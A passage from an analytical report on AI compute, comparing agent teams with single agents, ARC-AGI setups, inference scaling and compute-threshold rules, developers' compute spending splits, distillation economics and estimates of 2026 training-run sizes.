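3. The sub-agents search the web in parallel. Each one reads its results, decides what to look for next and sends back only its findings.
4. The lead agent combines the findings. If anything is missing, it creates more sub-agents.
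5. A citation agent matches the claims in the report to their sources, and the system returns the answer.

A single agent failed at this request because it searched slowly, one step at a time.

At first, the lead agent delegated poorly. Early versions created 50 sub-agents for simple questions. When the lead agent gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. In 2025, people still had to design much of how the agents divided their work. Anthropic's engineers added rules to the prompt, such as using one agent and 3–10 tool calls for a simple fact, and more than ten sub-agents for complex research.

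On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents beat a single Opus 4 by 90.2%. Teams also used far more compute, typically about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about 4 times for a single agent. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. The company concluded that teams work mainly because they can use enough tokens on a problem. It considered most coding tasks less suited to teams because fewer of their parts can run in parallel.

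### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

Testing whether teamwork itself helps requires giving single agents and teams the same resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Single agents and teams of up to four had the same tools, prompts and limit on total steps.

The researchers tried four kinds of team. Independent agents worked alone, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralised teams had an orchestrator that checked the work, decentralised teams debated until they agreed, and hybrid teams had both an orchestrator and direct contact between agents. The table shows average success rates and their changes relative to the single agent.

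| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +81% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39% | −70% |

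The change averaged −0.3% across all tasks and teams. The small differences mean little. For example, each kind of team made 160 attempts on the software test, so the hybrid team's deficit amounts to fewer than two tasks.

The large differences come from how easily each task could be divided among agents. In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted it. A team had one agent look up the recipe and another check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and messages between the agents used up part of the budget.

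Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This rule is loose, since the office tasks break it and the statistical model behind it explained only 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it. Checking each other's work had a smaller effect than readers might infer from one headline figure. The researchers estimated that coordination failures caused four times as much extra work among independent agents as in centralised teams, but the teams failed tasks only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent.

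The best team gained 9% at web browsing, compared with the 90% that Anthropic reported for research. The tests and models were different, but the contrast fits Anthropic's explanation that most of the benefit comes from using more tokens. A team is still useful because it can read far more than fits in a single agent's context window.

### Agent teams in 2026

Coordination overhead grows in larger agent teams. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in application-development tasks, each agent used fewer tokens as the team grew to about eight agents, then more as it grew further. Total token use rose throughout and more than doubled between eight agents and sixteen. These figures don't show whether the larger teams built better applications.

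According to users, agents have become much better at delegating. In *Joy & Curiosity #99*, a software developer's newsletter, Ball (2026) describes asking one agent to start three others and give them ordinary programming work without mentioning a new tool for testing database performance. The agent wrote the instructions, waited up to half an hour and reviewed the others' work. Two of the three had found the tool. The first agent then proposed changing the project's instructions and repeating the test with new agents. Ball credits GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with the improvement. A year earlier, Anthropic's engineers had needed to write rules for dividing up a web search.

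Users also build teams from rival companies' models. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes several users who dislike talking to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra but have Claude call it as a sub-agent for hard technical work. One advises telling the main agent to keep it "out of the weeds".

These anecdotes come from enthusiasts and include no comparison with a single agent. But they show that by 2026 people were using systems similar to Kokotajlo's bureaucracies for everyday work.

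### How much the setup adds on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 results separate a model's ability more clearly from the effect of the software around it, because the benchmark's organisers have tested the same models in two setups. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it in few moves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense a long conversation instead of losing it. The results for three OpenAI models in 2026 were:

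| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7%, cost $26,100 | 99.9%, cost $18,800 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3%, cost $24,200 | 100%, cost $4,100 |

The adapted setup added 30 to 37 points in each comparison. Changing the model made a larger difference. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it easily beat Sol's score in the adapted setup. The July comparison is the least reliable because OpenAI ran the adapted test itself.

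The adapted setup is a single model with a better memory, so these results don't measure teamwork. In the standard setup, the model has to work out again what it had already understood. On games that GPT-6 Astra solved both ways, the adapted setup used 49% fewer tokens. The amount of reasoning also had little effect on scores in the adapted setup, which ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% across reasoning settings, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup.

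Whether 70.3% or 100% is the fairer score for GPT-6.2 Astra depends on what is being measured. ARC Prize publishes both results and uses the standard setup to compare companies' models under identical conditions. Its co-founder François Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, rejects software built to solve the benchmark but accepts general features that every customer can use. By that standard, the 100% score fairly measures what a customer can get from the model.

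### Whether stronger models make the structure unnecessary

A carefully designed system is only a stopgap if a better model can do the same work alone. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work by Gao and others, who found that the benefits of teams shrink as models improve and that the strongest single models often beat teams. The 45% rule would help explain this, because better models push more tasks past the point where extra agents stop helping.

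On the older puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, for example, the startup Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles in December 2025 using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, about 15 points above the previous best, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Poetiq's software had the model write a program for each puzzle, ran and corrected the program, and combined several independent attempts, at a cost of just under $8 per puzzle. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% at $0.50 per puzzle. ARC Prize may have used different puzzles from Poetiq, but GPT-5.6 scored 17.5 points higher than Poetiq's system within seven months.

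The ARC-AGI-3 results limit this argument, since GPT-6.2 Astra still gained 30 points from a better memory. Stronger models seem to need fewer human-written strategies for particular tasks, but they still benefit from general facilities such as memory, tools and the ability to start other agents. With those facilities, they also build their own structure. In another test, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run code. For one maze game, it wrote a route-finding program, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and then wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened.

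Agent systems therefore supplemented better-trained models rather than replacing them. Even in 2025, Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the older model's token budget did. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the company's new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Better models get more out of each token, which makes long-running agents affordable.

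This is weaker evidence about the size of training runs, since a model can improve without a larger run, as GPT-5 probably did. But OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", so the company was still pursuing pre-training.

Inference can also produce training data. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's system for the board game Go. A neural network proposed moves, and a search program called it thousands of times to look ahead and find better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and repeated the cycle. After 40 days, the network could play at a professional level without the search. Ord noted in October 2025 that no one was yet known to have done this successfully with language models, though OpenAI had reportedly used o1 to generate training data for o3. A developer that trains this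 way needs inference to do it, so more compute for one no longer means less for the other.

### What inference scaling does to rules based on training compute

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's AI safety law, SB 53, both count only training compute. Ord argues that they therefore miss models made more capable by heavy inference. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP because it uses 10,000 times the usual inference.

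The size of the effect is uncertain, even by his own exchange rate between inference and pre-training. Four tenfold increases in inference would be worth between 81 and 10,000 times the pre-training, so the small model would be equivalent to one trained with between 8 × 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP. The lower figure is above the EU threshold but below California's. Cost also limits the problem, because an answer that normally costs one cent would cost $100. That is too expensive for wide use, but someone seeking help with a weapon might need only a few answers.

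In a separate objection, Epoch AI argues in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* that reasoning training adds more capability per FLOP than pre-training. If that continues, a model well under a compute threshold could be more capable than the models lawmakers had in mind when they set it.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds were never meant to measure danger precisely. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, described them as an initial filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* likewise proposes using the threshold to select models for evaluation, then using the results to decide what rules apply to their release. Ord largely agrees and wants to keep thresholds, because large models benefit from inference scaling too and the most capable systems will probably still take a lot of training compute. This argument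 works well for those systems, but a threshold cannot select a small model whose training compute falls below it.

Lawmakers could count inference as well. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two:

capability score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

The weights a and b set how much each kind of compute counts. Deciding what inference compute to enter is difficult. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that several parties can run parts of a task in parallel, and that one agent can store results for another to use, so it is often unclear where a single run begins and ends. Inference compute also depends on how much users buy after release, whereas a developer knows its training compute beforehand.

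Ord prefers to adjust the existing rules. One option is a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training enables heavy inference. Another is to test what models can do with a large inference budget. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that such tests should also vary the setup, since GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with a different one. The EU's code of practice for advanced models already requires developers to account for inference compute, but this normally applies only to models that cross the training threshold.

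*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines controls other than thresholds that apply when models are run, including monitoring by the companies that serve them. Of 20 such controls, 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. Ansari judges that they can work when the company running the model cooperates, but that none would be adequate against a highly capable state running a model itself.

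## How developers divide compute between experiments, training and users

Agents and long chains of reasoning gave developers a use for far more inference compute, and GPT-5 suggested that a new flagship model did not need a larger training run. If these changes made AI development "deployment-focused", that could mean that serving users takes a larger share of developers' compute, that final training runs take a smaller share of their R&D compute, or that developers spend less on training than before. When budgets grow severalfold a year, one of these can be true without the others.

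### OpenAI's spending in 2024

OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024. Epoch AI divided the total using press reports and its own estimates of what the released models cost to train:

| Use | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other R&D | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The R&D total depends on an accounting assumption. OpenAI's documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. R&D would total $6 billion if the cost was spread over three years, with final runs taking 8% of it, or $4 billion if the cost was not spread, with final runs taking 12%. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the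 last quarter are projections.

GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the spending on final runs. Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips and the training time imply that GPT-4.5 took between 86 million and 396 million H100-hours. At $1.50 to $3 an hour, the run cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, with a central value of about $390 million. Even the highest figure is about a quarter of the year's spending on R&D compute. GPT-4o cost far less, at about $53 million for 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation and $2 an hour.

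The other $4.5 billion went to running experiments, generating training data and training models that OpenAI never released. Some of those models may have been large, so a small share of spending on final runs does not mean that the rest went only to small experiments. Meta, for example, trained Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 H100s but did not release it, so this method would count that run as other R&D.

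### The filings of MiniMax and Z.ai

Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending on R&D compute. Because they also publish most of their models, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, could estimate the cost of the final runs separately. They converted each model's training compute into dollars:

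cost = training compute ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The peak speed is that of Nvidia's H800, about 10^15 FLOP per second, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. At 25% utilisation, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP takes 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu allowed for pre-training utilisation of 15–35% and prices of $1.50 to $3, so the same model could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. They assumed lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, though their main text gives 5–20% and their appendix 1–10%. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from such ranges, then compared the result with spending one quarter earlier, because a company pays for training before it releases a model.

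| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but that is too low because the R&D total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. The spending figure may also be too low, because a separate breakdown by Epoch AI puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025 alone, which would leave nothing for the last quarter of 2024. If MiniMax spent at that rate for a full year, final runs took about 17%. Z.ai's total covers only compute it bought from other companies, so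 its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

All these shares measure spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to find errors, so final runs account for a larger share of computation than of spending. If OpenAI's other R&D ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, those runs would still account for only about 18% of its R&D FLOP, compared with 9.6% of the spending.

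Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively more on final runs, since they can copy what works and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds in general.

The figures cover only one period for each company, so they show that final runs take a small share of R&D compute but not whether that share has fallen. A fall at OpenAI in 2025 is plausible because its spending on R&D compute rose to about $8 billion, while GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. But that comparison leaves out the final runs for OpenAI's other releases that year.

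### How much compute the largest developers have

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the total compute available to five American developers for research, training and inference. The figures below, from its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), are in millions of H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 (0.28–0.49) | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 4.5× |
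| Google DeepMind | 0.42 (0.21–0.78) | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 0.21 (0.15–0.30) | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 (0.12–0.48) | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.20 (0.17–0.24) | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) | 3.1× |

The developers' combined computing power grew from about 1.5 million H100-equivalents to 6.1 million in a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the unit compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so a Google TPUv7 chip, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, counts as 2.3. The estimates cover the chips a developer can use, including those it doesn't own or leaves idle. For Google and Meta, they leave out chips that serve cloud customers or recommend posts and advertisements.

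OpenAI's figures are among the better supported, because the company disclosed that the electrical power of its data centres grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts a year later. Epoch AI converted power into chips using the mix of models Nvidia was selling at the time. Its second estimate, made from OpenAI's cloud bills as a check, gives nearly the same total for the end of 2025, 1.64 million, but a higher one for the end of 2024, 0.51 million, which would lower the growth from 4.5× to 3.2×.

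The Anthropic figure for 2025 relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. OpenAI had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud spending that year was an even smaller share of OpenAI's, at 42%. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year. It also rents cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. Google and Meta do not disclose how much compute their AI laboratories receive, so Epoch AI had to guess. It estimates that DeepMind received between a third and two-thirds of Google's AI compute in 2025.

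### Whether serving users has displaced training

Only OpenAI's total comes with a split between R&D and inference. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between them in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. Anthropic's split comes from its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* combines figures from the filing with its own estimates. Here serving includes the most that Anthropic could have spent on free access to Claude:

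| Developer and period | R&D compute | Serving users | Serving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least $1.2 billion | At most $1.1 billion | At most 49% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | At most $3.0 billion | At most 34% |

The share of OpenAI's compute used to serve users roughly doubled in a year. At Anthropic, that share appears to have fallen from about half to a third, even as revenue grew fourteenfold. Epoch AI's estimates for the whole of 2025, derived from press reports, fit this decline: $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference, which puts serving at 40%. The reported figures may be slightly low, because the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gave a total of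 $7.3 billion for 2025 based on the filing. Serving accounted for about a fifth of compute spending at MiniMax in 2025 and about a twentieth at Z.ai.

The claim that inference is taking a larger share of compute is therefore right about OpenAI in 2025 but wrong about the industry in general. Anthropic's split is stronger evidence than OpenAI's because Anthropic used about two-thirds of its compute for R&D even though it had customers for more inference than it could supply. The filing does not disclose how Anthropic decides the split. Serving also became much more profitable, and Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

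Use can grow a lot even as its share of spending falls, because newer hardware produces more tokens for the same money. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its raw compute grew 2.6×.

OpenAI's figures leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI models in its own products. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these chips might add about 25% to OpenAI's compute. Counting them would raise the serving share for 2025 from half to about 60%. The 2024 figures leave them out too, so the omission doesn't by itself explain why the serving share rose between 2024 and 2025.

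R&D also uses inference. Anthropic counts its staff's use of Claude as R&D, and reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of attempts. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Running models could therefore take up a growing share of a developer's compute even when serving customers does not.

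OpenAI and Anthropic both increased their total spending on training and research. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose by about 60% between 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's rose nearly fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. OpenAI's increase was larger in chips than in spending. Applying R&D's share of each year's compute spending to OpenAI's capacity at the end of that year gives about 280,000 H100-equivalents for R&D in 2024 and 870,000 in 2025.

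At 40% utilisation, OpenAI could have reached 10^27 FLOP in four months with less than a third of those 870,000, if it could connect enough of them. By then, a larger run no longer required most of the company's research capacity. There is no comparable 2025 total for spending on final runs alone, which may have fallen at OpenAI while the rest of the R&D budget grew.

### Why heavy use favours smaller models

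The number of tokens a model will produce for users affects how large the developer should make it. Combining the 6 FLOP rule for training with the 2 FLOP rule for inference gives the total over a model's life:

total compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × tokens served

A model with 200 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If it then serves 100 trillion tokens, inference takes another 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 77% of the total. Inference uses more compute than training once the model has served more than three times as many tokens as it was trained on, or 30 trillion here.

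Suppose the developer could get the same quality from a model half the size by training it on three times as much data. Training would take 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, half as much again, but each token served would cost half as much. The total depends on how heavily people use the model:

| Tokens served | 200 billion parameters, 10 trillion training tokens | 100 billion parameters, 30 trillion training tokens |
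|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 30 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100 trillion | 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000 trillion | 41.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 21.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

At 100 trillion tokens, the smaller model uses 27% less compute. It would still use less if it needed up to 53 trillion training tokens to match the larger one, so the factor of three does not have to be exact.

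The saving has limits. A small model can store and compute only so much. Each further cut in size takes a larger increase in data to compensate, and below a certain size no amount of data is enough. Good training data is also scarce, and a developer cannot be sure in advance how popular a model will be.

Developers probably have a stronger incentive to keep models small than the formula suggests, because chips generally achieve lower utilisation when generating text than in pre-training, which makes each FLOP of inference more expensive. In 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on serving users, 34 times the estimated $53 million cost of GPT-4o's final training run. Even if GPT-4o accounted for only half of the serving bill, doubling the cost of its training would have paid for itself if it had made the model 6% cheaper to serve.

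In the example above, the smaller model also takes 50% more compute to train than the larger one, so heavy use can lead developers to train smaller models with more compute.

### What distillation adds

A developer can also make a small model good by distillation, which means training it, as the "student", to imitate a larger "teacher" model. The student can learn from text the teacher wrote or, if the developer has full access to the teacher, from the probability it assigns to each possible next token. A web page containing the phrase "she poured the" supplies only one next word, perhaps "tea". The teacher might assign 40% to "tea", 30% to "coffee" and 10% to "milk", which gives the student more information about the language than the single word does.

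The developer trains the teacher once and serves only the student. Consider a teacher with 1 trillion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Serving 100 trillion tokens with it would take another 2 × 10^26, for a total of 3.2 × 10^26. Instead, the developer could have the teacher write 2 trillion tokens, which takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and train a student with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens that include them, which takes 1.2 × 10^25. Serving the same users with the student takes 2 × 10^25. The total, including the teacher's training, is then about 1.6 × 10^26, half as much, and the saving grows with use. The student will usually be somewhat worse than its teacher, so this is worthwhile only if users accept the difference or if the teacher is too expensive to offer them at all.

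A company can also distil a competitor's model instead of paying for its own teacher model. Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, which Denain and Wu consider consistent with MiniMax's relatively high spending on final runs. Even at 10,000 tokens each, 13 million exchanges would total 130 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions used in pre-training. The exchanges would be more useful in post-training, where a modest number of good examples can teach a model how to approach a task.

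Estimates of a distilled model's training compute normally leave out the compute used to train its teacher, the model it learned from. If the developer never releases the teacher, Epoch AI's budgets count the teacher's training as other R&D, and it does not appear among the largest known runs. A developer could therefore release a series of small models while its largest training runs kept growing.

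## The models of 2026 and whether training runs are growing again

In early 2026 Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, checked its scenario AI 2027 against what had happened in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* found that compute was growing about as fast as the scenario predicted, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The group's best guess was that no leading company had used more compute on a single run than OpenAI had on GPT-4.5, by then about a year old. It called its uncertainty "extremely wide" because companies disclosed too little to rule out a larger run.

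Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 2.4 times as much training compute as GPT-4.5, which conflicts with that guess. The gap is smaller than the error in either estimate, and the graders may not have counted xAI as a leading company. But neither Epoch AI nor the graders had evidence of a run far above 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The models released over the next nine months provided such evidence, although only one developer of a leading model said anything specific about the size of its run.

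### Claude Mythos and what its price reveals

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. It was a large improvement on Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. According to one reading of Anthropic's chart, in the comments on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI*, Mythos Preview scored 8.4 points higher than Opus 4.6 on a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch AI finds that the best score rises by 14 points a year, so the gain was equivalent to about seven months of progress. This conversion is rough because Anthropic used a different set of benchmarks.

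A much larger training run could explain the jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the release, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models, but cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to Capybara, a new tier of models larger than Opus. If a one-off increase in compute caused the jump, later models should improve more slowly. The analysis also considers whether Anthropic may tune its models more closely to the benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate the score.

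Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, five times its prices for Opus 4.6. The cost of producing a token depends on how many parameters the token passes through, how much memory the model needs and which chips it runs on. The higher price therefore suggests that Mythos Preview is more expensive to run than Opus 4.6. We can't tell how much more expensive from the price alone, because it includes a margin, and Anthropic had little competition at this level and too few chips to meet demand. Prices have also varied within a tier. In 2025 Anthropic charged $15 and $75 for Claude Opus 4, three times what it later charged for Opus 4.6, a model in the same tier.

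Training compute also depends on the amount of training data, which we can't infer from even an exact cost per token. If Mythos Preview has five times as many active parameters as Opus, training it on the same amount of data would take five times the compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, data should grow in proportion to parameters, so training would take 25 times the compute. Starting from Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Opus 4, that gives a range of 7.5 × 10^26 to 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP. The true figure could be below this range if the higher price was mostly margin.

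OpenAI's prices show that price is an unreliable guide to the size of a training run. GPT-4.5 cost $75 for input and $150 for output. GPT-6 Astra, which came from a larger run, costs $10 and $50, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Ranking by input price would put GPT-4.5 first, Mythos Preview second and Astra last.

Benchmark scores are no better a guide to the size of a training run. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 beats Astra on several tests, including SWE-bench Pro for coding and ProofBench for formal mathematics. Anthropic could have achieved that with a larger run, better data or more effective reinforcement learning, and the scores don't show which.

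### GPT-5.5 and an estimate from company capacity

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the model, known inside the company as Spud, was a new base with a new round of pre-training. If outsiders are right that GPT-5 still used GPT-4o's base model, this was a bigger change than the version number suggests. CalcSnippets' *OpenAI's 10GW Compute Push Is the Kind of Infrastructure Story*, a short summary of the company's April announcement, reports that OpenAI said it trained GPT-5.5 on Nvidia GB200 systems at its Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas.

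The most detailed outside estimate comes from a commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, who put both Mythos and GPT-5.5 at about 10^27 FLOP. The commenter worked from the companies' total capacity:

1. In late 2025 each company had data centres with 1–2 gigawatts of power for all its work.
2. A run using 300 megawatts of that could have about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips.
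3. Either cluster can perform about 4 × 10^20 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic.
4. At 40% utilisation, three months of training gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

The calculation shows how large a training run the companies could have done, which is weaker than evidence of what they did. It assumes 300 megawatts, which is plausible because 200,000 H100s were about a ninth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 and a sixth of Anthropic's, by Epoch AI's estimates. It also assumes 8-bit arithmetic. Chips perform about half as many operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the older standard for training, which would lower the estimate to about 6 × 10^26 operations.

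OpenAI later said that Astra was its first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, so GPT-5.5 used at most 100,000. In 8-bit arithmetic, about 80,000 GB200 GPUs match 200,000 H100s. The commenter's figure is therefore possible, but only if OpenAI used most of that maximum.

Second, the commenter argued that Mythos and GPT-5.5 may have been the first models large enough to make good use of 10^27 FLOP. At 120 training tokens per active parameter, a ratio the commenter considered roughly optimal for a moderately sparse model, that much compute corresponds to 1.2 trillion active parameters. Such a model might have 5 to 10 trillion or more parameters in total. Older servers had too little memory to run it efficiently, but the systems that companies began installing in late 2025 have enough.

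Another reader objected that developers now activate a much smaller share of each model. GPT-4 reportedly used about one parameter in eight for each token, while the open Chinese model Kimi K2 uses about one in thirty. Training a 10-trillion-parameter model on 120 tokens per active parameter takes 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP if one parameter in eight is active, but 8 × 10^25 if one in thirty is. Sparser models often get more tokens per active parameter, which narrows the gap, but total size alone is not enough to tell whether a training run broke a record.

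Even the size of GPT-5 was in dispute. The commenter guessed that it had 300 to 900 billion parameters. The other reader pointed to slides from Nvidia's 2026 conference showing a "GPT-MoE" with 2 trillion parameters and the same context lengths as GPT-5. The commenter thought Nvidia might have reused its figures for GPT-4. The other reader replied that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters two years earlier.

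### A disclosed run as a check

Microsoft published enough about one of its 2026 models to make guessing unnecessary. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a reasoning model built on MAI-Base-1, which has a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active for each token. The company pre-trained it on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 35 billion × 30 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A further training stage on 3.55 trillion tokens, mostly science, mathematics and code, brings the total compute to 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP. This is about a third of the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP estimated for GPT-4, a model more than three years older.

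These figures leave out reinforcement learning, which Microsoft used to train three specialist models before combining them. The largest job used 4,096 GPUs to generate attempts and another 768 to update the model. To reach GPT-4's total, this stage would have had to use twice as much compute as everything before it.

In Microsoft AI's own tests, the finished model scores 97% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and competes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of benchmarks. Microsoft says it used no text from other language models in pre-training, so it did not get these results by distilling a larger rival. It trained a small model for a long time, on about 860 tokens per active parameter, which it says it does to make models compact enough for heavy use. A strong new model in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that its developer did a large training run.

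MAI-Base-1 also provides a test of the hardware method on recent chips. Microsoft trained the model on about 8,000 GB200 GPUs for roughly 510 hours. Each GPU can perform 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, 2.5 times as many as an H100. Assuming 40% utilisation would have given an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 2.4 times the actual figure. The chips averaged about 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 17% of their peak, which is only slightly more than Meta got from each H100 when it trained Llama 3.1 405B.

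The model's design is probably part of the reason. In a sparse network with few active parameters, each chip does little arithmetic relative to the data it has to move. A model with far more active parameters should use the chips better, so Microsoft's rate is a cautious assumption for OpenAI's run.

### GPT-6 Astra and Epoch AI's prediction

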